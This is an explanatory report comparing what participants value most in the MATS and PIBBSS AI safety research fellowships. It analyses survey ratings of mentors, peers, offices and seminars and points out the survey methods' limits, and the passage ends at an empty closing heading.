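# What participants value most in the MATS and PIBBSS AI safety fellowships

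## How MATS and PIBBSS work and how they survey participants

The MATS and PIBBSS fellowships bring people into AI safety research, which aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, by pairing them with experienced researchers as mentors. MATS participants most often named their mentors and their peers (the other participants in the same run) as what they valued most, while PIBBSS fellows wrote about new ideas, a research community and time in a shared office. Only MATS published participants' ratings of individual program elements (parts of a fellowship such as mentorship, seminars or the office). The public evidence from PIBBSS is mainly quotations from fellows and the organizers' own judgment.

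Staff of both programs publish retrospectives on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, describing how one run went and what they will change. The people who ran each program therefore also wrote the survey questions and chose which answers to publish.

### MATS

MATS ran its first program in the winter of 2021–22. In 2023 the initials stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment & Theory Scholars. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

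MATS staff choose mentors whose research they think is likely to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, and decide how many scholars each can take. Mentors largely set their own questions and tasks for applicants. For Winter 2023–24, for example, Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show him how far they got. MATS accepted 15% of applicants that winter, and individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. The summer before, one mentor took nobody because no applicant met the standard.

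Most people admitted are early in their careers. Of the participants in the winter cohort, 28% had a PhD or were working toward one, and almost half were students. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, anyone aged 18 or over may apply, from any country and without prior experience in AI safety.

The Summer 2023 program began with a remote Training Phase of about four weeks. According to MATS, scholars took a course called Alignment 201 in discussion groups and studied whatever else their mentors assigned. The Research Phase, the main part of the program, lasted eight weeks in Berkeley that summer and ten the following winter. Scholars who wanted to continue could apply for an Extension Phase of about four months, in which they worked more independently of their mentors. MATS admitted 25 of the 33 who applied after Summer 2023.

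A mentor meets each scholar at least once a week. Winter scholars reported a median of two hours of contact a week and an average of three. Mentors vary a lot in how much they decide. Around a quarter of the Summer 2023 scholars said they had total creative control over their research direction, about as many picked a project from a list or received one from the mentor, and the rest fell somewhere in between. Roughly half had a mentor who discussed only the project's high-level direction, while the others had mentors who went into implementation details.

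MATS regards mentors' time as its scarcest resource, and much of its other support reduces their workload. In Summer 2023 this included Scholar Support, optional and confidential one-on-one coaching on topics such as planning, productivity and careers. By the next winter MATS had largely replaced it with Research Management, in which staff check in regularly with scholars about their research and report to the mentors. Scholars also get a stipend, housing, an office, seminars by outside researchers, workshops, networking events and a Community Manager they can talk to about conflicts or mental health. They write a research plan halfway through the program and give a ten-minute talk at the end. Most of the winter cohort lived and worked at Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley, so for them the benefits of the office and of peers were hard to separate.

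### PIBBSS

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Its founders reasoned that people who study brains, evolution, economies or legal institutions already knew a lot about complex and intelligent behavior, and that AI safety was making little use of that knowledge. PIBBSS called this its "bet" in its report on the first fellowship, which ran in 2022. The 20 fellows that year included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four people from physics and complex systems, three biologists and two economists.

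PIBBSS fellows are further along in their academic careers than most MATS scholars. Nora and Dusan, who organized the 2023 fellowship, described fellows as typically PhDs or postdocs and estimated that their average research experience had risen by about three years since 2022. One 2023 fellow was an assistant professor of law who studied how liability rules could reduce catastrophic risk from AI. For 2024, PIBBSS described the usual level as PhD or above.

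The fellowship lasts about three months. Since many fellows arrive knowing little about AI risk, the early runs began with a reading group, which lasted six weeks in 2022. The program itself has included retreats, talks by researchers from inside and outside AI safety, and feedback from the organizers. In 2023 the organizers added three written project reports per fellow and a closing symposium. They also brought everyone to Prague for a six-week residency, where the fellows worked together in one office.

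A PIBBSS mentor comes from AI alignment and works on a joint project with a fellow from another discipline. One 2023 mentor told Nora and Dusan that in meetings the fellow mostly reported the week's findings, while the mentor encouraged him and offered contacts and resources. A handful of fellows that year had no mentor because the organizers liked their research direction and trusted them to work alone.

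### What each program is for

MATS trains researchers within its mentors' existing agendas. It builds what it calls a portfolio of research bets by choosing mentors, then admits scholars according to each mentor's specifications. In 2026, for example, one large group of mentors opened its stream with a session at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organizations pitched projects. Participants then had about a week to try projects before stating their preferences.

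PIBBSS first recruits people for their expertise, then looks for an AI safety question where that expertise is relevant. Applicants for the current cohort did not need a project in mind. PIBBSS offered to work one out with them and find a mentor during the interviews.

MATS and PIBBSS also support different kinds of research. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gave PIBBSS $25,000, wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that he saw it as mainly supporting "blue sky" or basic research. He thought some of this research had a low chance of success but might be critical if alignment proves harder than he expects. He estimated that the technical research at MATS was about half basic and half applied.

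The contrast has exceptions, since some MATS scholars have PhDs and some have a lot of freedom over their projects, but it still matters for interpreting the surveys. Someone who joins a mentor's agenda depends on that mentor for the research question. A neuroscientist who brings her own method may mainly need to learn what AI safety researchers care about, and many people can teach her that. The two groups therefore probably value mentors and peers differently.

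| Run | Participants | Mentors | Main period and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Summer 2023 | 60 scholars | 15 | 8 weeks, Berkeley; 10 scholars remote |
| MATS Winter 2023–24 | 63 scholars | 20 or 23 | 10 weeks, Berkeley; 5 scholars fully remote |
| PIBBSS 2022 | 20 fellows | 14 | 12 weeks; optional office in Prague |
| PIBBSS 2023 | 18 fellows | 11 | 3 months, the second half in Prague |
| PIBBSS 2024 | 12 projects listed | not stated | 3 months, London |

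MATS gives both figures for its winter mentors. Its breakdown into seven returning and 16 new ones adds up to 23.

MATS has since grown a great deal. It planned its Summer 2026 program for 120 participants and 100 mentors, its largest to date, and moved to three fellowships a year with the autumn 2026 cohort. The main program now runs for 10 to 12 weeks and the extension for 6 to 12 months. MATS takes applicants in seven tracks, including policy, systems security and biosecurity as well as technical research. The organization now goes by MATS Research and calls its participants fellows.

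PIBBSS has stayed close to its original size. It planned for about 20 researchers in its first winter cohort, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It has over 73 alumni. The parent organization is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS.

### The survey questions

MATS has asked about the value of its program elements in four ways, and the answers can't be treated as equivalent: how satisfied scholars were with an element, how much of the program's total value it provided, how much money would replace it, and which element was most valuable.

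Satisfaction ratings are the simplest measure. Scholars rated their mentors out of 10, and those who had used Scholar Support rated how likely they were to recommend it to future scholars on the same scale. Scores out of 10 are not necessarily comparable, because the numbers can mean different things for different parts of the program. For seminars, 1 meant "not worth attending" and MATS reserved 10 for a talk that had significantly changed a scholar's research interests or priorities, so a scholar could give a 7 to a talk they were very glad to have heard. A rating of the whole program also doesn't show which parts scholars valued. In January 2026 MATS reported an average of 9.4 out of 10 for its latest program, which is equally consistent with superb mentors and ordinary seminars or the reverse.

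For Summer 2023, MATS also asked scholars what share of the program's value came from their mentor. Because the shares of all the program's elements must add up to 100%, a scholar can think very highly of a mentor and still credit that mentor with less than half of the value.

A worse mentor can account for a larger share of a program's value, as in the following invented example. Ana's mentor reads her drafts closely and talks her out of a project that would have failed, and she rates him 9/10. She also finds two co-authors at neighboring desks and meets her next employer at a networking dinner. She attributes a third of the program's value to her mentor, half to her peers and a sixth to everything else. Ben works remotely with a mentor who often cancels meetings. He rates the mentor 6/10 but attributes 80% of the value to him, because he got little else out of the program.

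An element's share can also stay the same while the element improves. Winter scholars gave the Lighthaven office about the same weight as alumni gave the offices of earlier programs. MATS staff thought the other elements had improved since those programs. If so, the equal weight could mean that the Lighthaven office was better than the earlier ones.

In the winter survey, scholars could mark an element as the "most valuable part of MATS". Fifteen of the 61 respondents didn't mark any element that way, so the favorites of a quarter of them are unknown. For its 2024 alumni survey, MATS published one figure per element that combined the "most valuable part of MATS" and "significant portion of value added" responses. An element that nearly everyone finds useful can rank first in these figures even if few people consider it the most valuable.

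For the money question, MATS asked participants roughly how large a grant would have to be for them to value it as much as the meetings they had received. MATS took the question from a review of her own work that the coach Lynette Bye published in 2020. Unlike a score out of 10, it makes respondents compare the service with something concrete. However, the answers depend on how much money respondents have, and they vary widely. One Summer 2023 scholar valued Scholar Support at $40,000 and confirmed that this was not a typo. With a few dozen respondents, an answer like that changes the mean a lot but barely affects the median, so the median is more reliable. MATS published these sums for its coaching and research management but not for mentors or peers, so they can't be used to rank mentors against peers.

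Besides these four, MATS asked some questions at both the start and the end of the Research Phase, such as how many professionals in the field a scholar would feel comfortable approaching for advice. Scholars could not see their first answer when they gave the second. A few reported fewer such contacts at the end than at the start, which MATS attributed to day-to-day variation in people's judgments.

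### Net promoter scores

For several of its ratings MATS gives a net promoter score (NPS) next to the average. Companies use the measure to summarize answers to the question "how likely are you to recommend this?":

NPS = (% of respondents answering 9 or 10) − (% answering 6 or below)

Suppose that of ten respondents, five answer 9 or 10, three answer 7 or 8, and two answer 6 or below. The score is 50 − 20 = +30. The three who answered 7 or 8 count only toward the total number of respondents. The scale runs from −100, where everyone answers 6 or below, to +100, where everyone answers 9 or 10.

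The NPS therefore gives more weight to enthusiastic answers than an average does. Ten answers of 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6 and 5 have a mean of 8.1 and an NPS of +30. Nine 8s and one 9 have the same mean but an NPS of only +10. The Alignment 201 course averaged 6.8 out of 10 in Summer 2023, but its NPS was −18.

The NPS cut-offs don't match how some respondents use the scale. One MATS mentor, discussing the scores that mentors gave to scholars, wrote that they had given plenty of 7s and 8s to people who were exciting to work with, and felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. The formula treats 7s and 8s as indifference. Individual answers also affect the NPS more in small groups. One person moving from an 8 to a 9 shifts it by less than two points in a cohort of 60, but by more than five among 18 fellows.

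### When MATS asked, and what PIBBSS published

MATS participants rated the program's elements at two points. Scholars gave the first ratings at the end of the Research Phase, when the experience was fresh but before most of its effects on their careers. The 2024 alumni survey went to people from the first four programs, some of them two years after they took part. Seventy-two replied, or 46% of those alumni. MATS separately surveyed the 36 scholars in the extension that ran from April to July 2024, once at the end and again about five months later. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis, describes another alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, which had 123 respondents, and warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to take part.

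PIBBSS also surveyed participants, but Nora and Dusan published only anonymous passages from the final survey of fellows and mentors, with no scores for mentorship, the residency or anything else. The few counts PIBBSS has published come from mentors. In 2022, for instance, eight of the ten who responded said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. Fellows may well have given numerical ratings that PIBBSS didn't publish, since the 2023 retrospective draws on a longer internal report and PIBBSS offers the full version of the 2024 retrospective only to funders.

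## What MATS scholars said at the end of the program

In 2023 and 2024, MATS published detailed ratings from two cohorts. The first cohort's Research Phase ran from July 10 to September 1, 2023, and the second's ran from January 8 to March 15, 2024. The program was then about half its current size.

Both cohorts liked the program. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) reports that summer scholars rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 8.9/10 on average, with no rating below 6 and a net promoter score (NPS) of +69. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, May 2024) reports an average of 9.2 and an NPS of +74 for winter scholars.

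### Scores for mentors

Summer scholars rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average, with a net promoter score of +29. Most of the ratings were high, but a few were low. The winter average was 8.1.

Scholars rated one-on-one help from MATS staff almost as highly. In summer, those who had used Scholar Support gave it 7.9, with an NPS of +28. In winter, the median scholar gave both mentorship and Research Management 8/10, but credited mentorship with a "significant portion" of the program's value and Research Management with only a "small portion".

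It is unclear how good an 8 is. Vaniver, a LessWrong reader, raised this problem about the scores mentors gave to scholars' research. In the summary of the summer retrospective, Rocket and colleagues had written that mentors rated their enthusiasm for the research continuing at 7/10 or higher for 94% of scholars. Vaniver asked how many had received a 9 or 10, and argued that because people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral, the figure was closer to "6% of scholars failed" than to "94% of scholars succeeded".

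The MATS team replied by pointing to the scale's labels. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if the research stopped, a 5 meant the mentor was on the fence, and a 1 meant stopping would be fine. Mentors gave 18% of the projects a 10 and 28% a 9, so 46% of the ratings were clearly enthusiastic. Another 48% were the disputed 7s and 8s.

A reader replied that people tend to inflate their scores even when 5 is supposed to be the middle. The same reader thought 46% was a significant result but felt that the summary oversold it, and would have preferred plain averages without interpretation. The mentor who felt bad about giving 9s and 10s commented in this thread, which shifted a reader's view a bit. The discussion also revealed that the published chart had cut off the 10s, and MATS corrected it.

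Part of the objection also applies to scholars' ratings of their mentors, though nobody in the thread applied it to them. An average of 8.0 could mean that scholars were delighted but rarely give 10s, or that they were only mildly pleased but give 8s easily. The questions about how much of the program's value came from mentors are more informative, because scholars had to compare mentors with everything else in the program.

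### Who credited their mentors most

In Summer 2023, 61% of scholars reported that at least half of the value of MATS came from their mentor. Their answers varied much more than the satisfaction scores did, which Rocket and colleagues attributed to some scholars highly valuing the cohort and the wider Berkeley research community.

Individual scholars' comments fit this explanation. A scholar who credited the mentor with 90% of the value described conversations in which the mentor noticed slight misconceptions in the scholar's thinking. One who answered 50% was almost as positive, saying the mentor had given great advice on direction, obtained access to models and computing budget, and introduced people who became collaborators. One who answered 20% said the mentor had mostly listened, made a few introductions and reviewed the paper. Two nearly identical comments, both describing the mentor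 as "amazing for our research", accompany answers of 65% and 40%. They may come from teammates who shared an opinion of their mentor but valued the rest of the program differently, though a copying error is also possible.

After controlling for how highly scholars rated their mentors, MATS found that those who would otherwise have spent the summer working at an alignment organization attributed more of the program's value to their mentor.

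Rocket and colleagues suggested that these scholars already had some connection to the field, for example through an earlier internship or training program, and so got less out of meeting peers and Berkeley researchers. If so, their mentors may have helped them no more than mentors helped other scholars. For example, if a mentor is worth 6 units to every scholar, while the community is worth 2 units to a scholar who already knows people in the field and 6 to a newcomer, then the mentor provides 75% of the total value (6/8) for the first scholar and 50% (6/12) for the second.

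This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. MATS reported the direction of the association but not its size, and it inferred scholars' connections from what they said they would have done without the program. Scholars who could have worked at an alignment organization probably differ from newcomers in other ways too. They may have more research experience, or may have applied to MATS specifically to work with a mentor whose research they already knew.

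Scholars also gave mentors more credit if they saw their publication record as a career obstacle at the start of the program but no longer did at the end. MATS took this to mean that mentors were especially valuable to scholars who managed to publish. At most a quarter of respondents, or about 15 people, could have changed their minds this way, since 75% still considered their publication record an obstacle at the end. It may also be that having a paper to show for the summer made scholars more grateful to their mentors.

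Scholars who reported more improvement in developing a theory of change (an account of how their research would reduce the risk from AI) tended to give mentors a smaller share. So did scholars who reported more productive hours thanks to Scholar Support. Neither result is surprising, because the shares have to add up to 100%.

If the explanation about connections is right, PIBBSS fellows should also benefit a lot from the community, since many are new to the field.

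### Mentors and peers in the winter cohort

For the winter survey, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues sorted scholars' answers about mentorship into four categories: "little or no value added", "small portion of value added", "significant portion of value added" and "most valuable part of MATS". Answers from 38% of scholars fell into the last category.

Scholars in the mentorship category described mentors who were closely involved. One mentor read the scholar's updates every day, sent ideas several times a week and helped write the paper. The category could also include help from people other than the mentor. Another scholar praised their mentor's advice on research directions and credited one of the mentor's collaborators with teaching them a lot of machine learning engineering.

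Scholars in the lower categories complained mainly about their mentors' lack of time or involvement. One remote scholar met their mentor only once a week for 20 to 30 minutes in the last weeks of the program, mostly to report on progress. A scholar who got "little or no value" from mentorship still called the mentor brilliant and encouraging, but wished she had known the project in more detail. This scholar got enough guidance from another scholar, a research manager and conversations with the rest of the cohort.

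Peers came second. Among the scholars for whom mentorship was not the most valuable part, 50% said that the cohort of peers was. The 50% applies only to that group. Converting it into a share of all scholars requires deciding how to count the 15 of 61 respondents who didn't mark any element as most valuable.

The 38% who chose mentorship must be 23 of the 61 respondents (37.7%), which leaves 38 others. If the 15 are among those 38, half of the 38 is 19 people, or 31% of all respondents. If the 15 are excluded, 23 others remain, and half of them is 11 or 12 people, or about 19% of all respondents.

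| Most valuable part | If the 15 count among the others | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Mentorship | 23 (38%) | 23 (38%) |
| Peers | 19 (31%) | 11 or 12 (about 19%) |
| Only some other element | 4 (7%) | 11 or 12 (about 19%) |
| Nothing marked | 15 (25%) | 15 (25%) |

The first reading is more likely to be right. It follows the literal wording, since mentorship was not the most valuable part for someone who marked nothing. It also gives a whole number of people. The published figure should have been 48% or 52% under the second reading, unless MATS rounded it loosely.

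The size of mentors' lead over peers depends on which reading is used. On the first, the gap is four people, which is too small to infer much about how another cohort would have answered. On the second, about twice as many scholars chose mentors as chose peers. MATS later described mentors and peers as the top elements for this cohort and for the alumni it surveyed in 2024.

The figures for peers in the table may be minimums. The wording of the retrospective doesn't rule out that scholars rated each element separately and that some marked both mentorship and peers as most valuable. The 50% covers only people who did not choose mentorship, so it would leave out anyone who marked both.

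The summer and winter surveys asked different questions about mentorship, so the drop from 61% to 38% is not good evidence that mentors became less important. In summer, 61% of scholars attributed at least half of the value to their mentor, so mentorship was the most valuable element, or tied for it, for at least that share. In winter, a quarter of respondents marked nothing, and 23 of the 46 who marked something, or half, chose mentorship. Chance could easily produce the difference between 61% and 50% in groups this small, even before allowing for the different wording.

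Rocket and colleagues also listed the median winter answer for most elements, but not for peers. The median scholar considered mentorship and the office each a "significant portion" of the value. Research Management, seminars, workshops, strategy discussions, community health support and other connections, including networking outside MATS, were each a "small portion".

The office ranks equal to mentorship by median, but far fewer scholars can have considered it the most valuable part of the program. If the more likely reading of the peer figure is correct, at most four people chose the office without also choosing mentors or peers. This is probably because nearly everyone benefits from an office but few people would name it first.

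MATS also asked scholars at the start and end of the winter program what obstacles stood between them and a successful alignment career. "Mentorship" and "collaborators" were among the obstacles that declined most, along with experience in a specific research agenda and writing grant proposals. These answers suggest that scholars had more of these things by the end of the program, but they don't show which parts of the program scholars valued most.

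### Seminars

MATS hosted 12 seminars with guest speakers that winter, and scholars rated them 6.8/10 on average. This rating can't be compared with the 8.1 for mentors, because the standard for a 10 was much higher for seminars.

The groups of respondents also differed. Both the seminars and the surveys about them were optional. Scholars who expected a talk to be useless could skip it and never rate it, which probably raised the average rating. People with strong opinions may also have been more willing to fill in a survey, which could have moved the average either way.

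MATS also asked scholars how each event compared with their expectations. Events exceeded expectations in 33% of the ratings, fell short in 23%, and did neither in 44%. Seminars rated "about as valuable as expected" also averaged 6.8, so that score means scholars got roughly what they had hoped for from talks they chose to attend, not that they were disappointed.

Seminars ranked below mentorship on the question that covered both, where the median scholar called seminars a small portion of the program's value. That question is a better basis for comparing the two than the scores out of 10.

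In summer, a couple of scholars gave seminars, which their peers rated well even compared with talks by experienced researchers.

### Working in the same place

Of the 23 seminars in Summer 2023, 11 were in person, 11 were remote and one was hybrid. Scholars rated the in-person seminars 0.9 points higher on average (p = 0.0088).

The format may not have caused the gap. Rocket and colleagues pointed out that the gap depended on which researchers lived in the Bay Area and which scholars chose to attend which talks. Perhaps the local speakers were better, or worked on topics closer to the scholars' own. Ratings of the same talk also aren't independent evidence about the format, because one excellent speaker raises all of them. If the test treated every rating as independent, the p-value is too low. MATS said it would choose an in-person seminar over a remote one if all else were equal. That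 preference is reasonable, but this comparison provides little support for it.

Scholars also felt comfortable asking more professionals for advice by the end of the program, with a median increase of 4.5 people in summer and 5 in winter. The summer chart leaves out one scholar who went from 0 to 999 and explained that they now felt able to message anyone. Winter scholars also gained a median of 5 people they could approach about collaborating on a project.

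Remote scholars gained fewer contacts. Rocket and colleagues took this as a reason to think that the networking events had helped, since the count of contacts also included fellow scholars and didn't by itself show where the contacts came from. But remote scholars missed the shared housing and office as well as the events, so their smaller gains are better evidence for the value of attending in person than for the value of any particular event. Only five winter scholars were fully remote, so the difference could easily be due to who those five were.

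Scholars' ratings of events suggest that they went to meet people from outside the program. They gave the highest rating to EA Global: Bay Area, a conference of the effective altruism movement. They were less happy with a lunch at FAR Labs, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, because there were too many MATS scholars for each person who worked there. A dinner with members of Constellation, another AI safety office, scored about one point higher than in the previous program. MATS attributed the increase mainly to moving the dinner from its own office to Constellation's, where scholars met more Constellation members.

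Scholars' comments from the summer illustrate how working together helped. One scholar wrote that everyone talked about their research all day, so people quickly heard whether an approach was likely to fail or what they should read. The scholar guessed that this improved the process of revising research ideas "perhaps by a factor of 3". Without MATS, another scholar would have worked remotely with the same mentor, and they doubted they would have been very productive in what they called a much worse environment. This comparison comes close to separating the value of the place from the value of the mentor, though it relies on one person's guess about how a remote summer would have gone.

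The Lighthaven campus did not get noticeably more weight in the ratings than earlier offices had, but the comparison is weak. Rocket and colleagues noted that many scholars had never worked in an office before and had little to compare Lighthaven with. The alumni also answered after more time had passed.

Most scholars didn't share MATS's worry that living and working on the same site would be too much for people, or too informal. Forty-four said their work-life balance felt appropriate, eight said they worked too much and four said they didn't work enough. Of the in-person scholars, 47 thought the campus struck the right balance between cozy and professional, while eight would have preferred a more professional office.

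Mentors had more complaints about the venue. One had to meet scholars on a couch in a public area because there weren't enough meeting rooms. Another liked the venue but got less done there than at Constellation, mostly because people kept interrupting.

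## What MATS alumni and PIBBSS fellows said

MATS reports that 82% of alumni who responded to a 2024 survey called their peers either the "most valuable part of MATS" or a "significant portion of value added", compared with 72% for mentorship. The 72 respondents came from the first four programs, the last of which ran in summer 2023.

### Why peers came out ahead

Winter scholars had put mentorship first, but both results can be right. The winter figure of 38% for mentorship counts only "most valuable" answers, while the alumni percentages also include "significant portion" answers. Suppose ten people answered like this:

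| | Most valuable part | Significant portion | Small portion or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Peers | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Mentors lead by four to three on the top answer alone. Peers lead by eight to seven once the "significant portion" answers count too.

Differences between mentors could produce this pattern. A scholar often has just one mentor, and if that person is too busy, the mentorship is worth little, but the scholar also has dozens of peers and only needs to work well with a few. MATS found that less valuable mentors generally had very limited time for their scholars or less mentoring experience. The most valuable mentors had more time and experience, and several were safety researchers at companies that train the largest AI models.

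The lead is also small. If all 72 people answered the question, about 59 rated peers highly and 52 rated mentorship highly, a gap of seven. In that case, at least 39 alumni, more than half, must have rated both highly.

Alumni may also have come to value peers more as time passed. Regular meetings with a mentor usually end with the program, while a peer can become a co-author a year later. According to *Summer 2022*, a page on MATS's website, alumni report that their connections with peers had the largest impact on them years later. The page gives no figures and also advertises the program to applicants. Relationships with mentors can last too. One alumnus in the 2024 survey had been in productive discussion with their mentor for almost two years.

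Research collaborators were the most common connection alumni reported making, at 63%, followed by a mentor or adviser at 54%, while 15% reported none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. Some of the collaborators may have been Bay Area researchers whom alumni met at MATS events, rather than fellow scholars. Even so, 46% said that at their current career stage they would benefit from more connections to collaborators.

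Some alumni found it hard to separate one source of value from another. One said the most valuable part was absorbing how experienced alignment researchers see the world. This came mostly from mentorship, but the alumnus thought other contact with experienced people "fills the same niche". Another gained most from a better picture of the field, which they picked up through "an osmosis process" from seminars, peers, other mentors and people at parties. This is some evidence that seminars helped, but the alumnus didn't say how much. A third was glad to work for two months without thinking about food or logistics.

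### Negative experiences and missing answers

MATS also asked alumni whether the program had harmed any of the career outcomes they had reported, and many said no. Most of the published complaints are about what people gave up to attend. One alumnus said they would probably have become a better engineer by staying in a machine learning job. Another said the program slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor, because they had left to work on something unrelated. A third said that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk took quite a lot of time away from research.

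Peers were rated well on average, but two alumni were less positive about the social side of MATS. One called the overall experience slightly negative because it made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community. Their interest in the field slowed, though they didn't blame only MATS. Another described MATS as one of the most significant events of their life and considered it extremely positive "on all counts except socially".

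More than half of the alumni, roughly 85 people, didn't answer the survey. Mentors would have come out ahead overall if they had led peers by eight people in that group, a margin of less than ten percentage points. Alumni who had stayed in touch with their cohort were probably more likely both to reply and to value their peers, which would have inflated the figure for peers. But alumni who were still working with their mentors could also have been more likely to reply and to value their mentors, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

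The respondents were probably also more involved in the field than the average alumnus. Of those who replied, 78% described their current work as alignment research, either in a job or independently. Only one person in the published statistics was working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). Two more alumni with such jobs replied in September 2024, too late to be included. MATS noted that several others also replied late, so these two replies don't show that late respondents had typically left safety work, but they do show how a few extra answers can change the results of a survey this small.

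### Scholars who stayed for the extension

Thirty-six winter scholars took part in the extension that began in April 2024. Sixteen of them, most of whom had worked in London, answered the survey that MATS ran near the end of the extension. Eighteen of the 36 took part in the survey and interviews about five months later.

Scholars valued the extension because it gave them autonomy and time to finish their work. Many felt that by the end of the ten-week main program they had only just built up momentum and were far from publishable results. One scholar, Sara Price, thought the extension was "actually the most valuable part of MATS" because its looser structure gave scholars more time to explore independently and collaborate with people who had other mentors. MATS listed no winter rating for time, so its ratings may have left out something scholars cared about a lot.

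Scholars also found Research Management more helpful than in the main program. MATS attributed this largely to mentors being less involved and scholars having to work more independently. Scholars mentioned emotional support, accountability, help with choosing research directions and advice on dealing with their mentors.

This suggests that a research manager can replace part of what a mentor provides. Answers from the winter survey also suggest this. MATS asked scholars whether their mentor could have given them the same help with extra time, and would have been willing to. Only 7% thought their mentor would probably or certainly have provided better support than the research manager.

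However, MATS improved the service while mentors were stepping back, so some of the increase in value may have come from those improvements. MATS expanded the London team to two people, who held weekly meetings and helped scholars submit papers to conferences. The benefits also varied. Very independent scholars needed little help, while some junior ones, who had rarely worked with a manager, weren't sure how to use the service.

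The extra freedom also left some scholars feeling isolated or missing the collaborative energy of the main program. Almost half of the 36 scholars worked remotely. Of those who had signed up for the London office, 58% used it regularly, 25% less often and 17% hardly ever. When MATS asked for advice for future participants, scholars recommended finding collaborators early, preparing for a mentor who engages much less, and introducing oneself to people at the office, even if it meant "awkwardly walking up to them".

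These comments are useful evidence about peers because they come from people who had lived and worked with a cohort and then had fewer peers around them. They may understate the problem, since most respondents to the first survey worked in London, while remote scholars had the fewest people around them. MATS acknowledged that respondents might not represent everyone, but said the findings strongly matched what its staff had observed and heard informally from alumni.

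The extension has since become a larger part of the program. In January 2026 MATS reported that about 75% of scholars continued into it and that it made up about 60% of all the time scholars spent at MATS.

### PIBBSS fellows on ideas, people and offices

PIBBSS fellows named several of the same benefits, though only in quotations the organizers selected. None of the public reports includes fellows' rankings of program elements or a comparison with seminars.

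The report on the 2022 fellowship quotes no fellows. PIBBSS itself thought most of the value came from researchers better understanding AI risk and possible research directions. Six of the 20 fellows had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, ten had heard of it but not encountered the technical discussions, and only four had encountered those discussions. The organizers believed that 11 to 15 fellows gained significant exposure to the subject and that the program produced three to five long-term collaborations among fellows and mentors. They also thought retreats had done more than talks to bring researchers together. This is the closest any of the reports comes to comparing talks with something else, but it is the organizers' opinion and concerns only networking.

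For 2023, Nora and Dusan published passages from four fellows. One valued exposure to important ideas and "access to people who can give feedback", on small points or on whether the research was worth doing. This fellow also found the Prague office very good for productivity and wrote most of a 70+ page paper there in about six weeks. Another was glad to have "a research community to be part of", a concrete project, and a sense of what full-time alignment research is like.

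In the third passage, a fellow said that thanks to PIBBSS they had seriously collaborated with five people on research and two on engineering, and felt comfortable approaching around 30 new people with research questions. That is far more than the median of five professional contacts that the MATS winter cohort gained, but one selected answer is weak evidence about the typical PIBBSS fellow. In the fourth, a fellow said they had learned that methods from computational neuroscience can't simply be carried over to interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

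These answers fit the idea that people who are new to AI safety benefit especially from its community. None of the four fellows named a mentor among the things they valued, although some of the people who gave feedback may have been mentors. This isn't strong evidence that mentors mattered less at PIBBSS, because there are only four passages and the organizers chose them all.

### Fellows without mentors

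Some fellows in 2023 had no mentor. Nora and Dusan judged afterwards that this arrangement "essentially worked well" and could partly relieve the field's shortage of mentors, which suggests that not every fellow needs a mentor.

The other fellows might not have managed without a mentor. The organizers had picked people they trusted to work alone, and these people still had the reading groups, the retreats, the other fellows and some help from the organizers. Nora and Dusan didn't publish a comparison between the work of fellows with and without mentors, or say how the fellows without mentors felt about the arrangement.

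Some fellows with mentors needed little guidance from them. One mentor said a project had gone about as well as they could have hoped "with very little effort from me in terms of guidance". The fellow had sent pages of useful mathematical and philosophical ideas every week.

Less experienced researchers probably need more help. In 2022, fellows with little research experience had a harder time, and PIBBSS thought they would have benefited from more structure. The same report suggested running part of the program with less mentoring and relying more on organizers, peers and junior AI researchers. PIBBSS liked the idea because mentors are scarce, but expected it to be hard to do well.

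### A shared office in London

In 2024, PIBBSS fellows worked for three months at LISA, the London AI safety office that MATS was using for its extension. One fellow told PIBBSS that this was "definitely an improvement over working from home" or from an office where people didn't work on AI alignment. The comparison with other offices suggests that the people at LISA were part of the benefit. Another fellow liked being around many people who were "working intensely on interesting things". The program director, Clem von Stengel, also organized events that drew on the researchers in London, and some fellows said they got a lot out of them.

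Yet PIBBSS listed "better cohort cohesion" among the needs raised by fellows and mentors. Sharing an office for about twice as long as the previous cohort evidently wasn't enough. PIBBSS didn't explain the problem. Fellows may have socialized with other researchers at LISA and spent less time with each other. Their projects also had little in common, ranging from the mathematics of how neural networks learn to background research for a journalist. Losing the closing retreat to budget cuts probably weakened cohesion too.

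The feedback from London is a reason to distinguish between other fellows and the wider research community, because a fellow can benefit greatly from an office full of AI safety researchers without feeling close to the other fellows.

### Surveys since 2024

Neither program appears to have published a newer survey in which participants compare program elements. PIBBSS's latest public retrospective seems to be its report on the 2024 fellowship.

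Respondents to the MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 answered a different question, about how the program had helped them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports that the most common answer was increased research or technical skill, which 32 respondents chose. A stronger résumé followed with 30, professional connections with 24, a reference from a mentor with 21 and one-on-one support from MATS staff with 13. These categories don't correspond to mentors and peers, because a scholar can learn a skill from either, and a professional connection could be a peer, a mentor or someone from outside the program.

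The analysis also misdescribes its own numbers. It concludes that connections and stronger résumés dominate the list and that respondents named skills less often, although skills came first. That conclusion makes sense only if one adds résumés, connections and references together. MATS (2026), a wider analysis of how the program selects participants, advises treating the alumni survey as an upper bound on the program's benefits because of who tended to answer.

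In January 2026, MATS reported an overall rating of 9.4 out of 10, with a median of 10. At least half of the respondents therefore gave the highest possible score, so the rating had little room to rise if mentoring, the office or anything else improved.

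## How the programs changed in response

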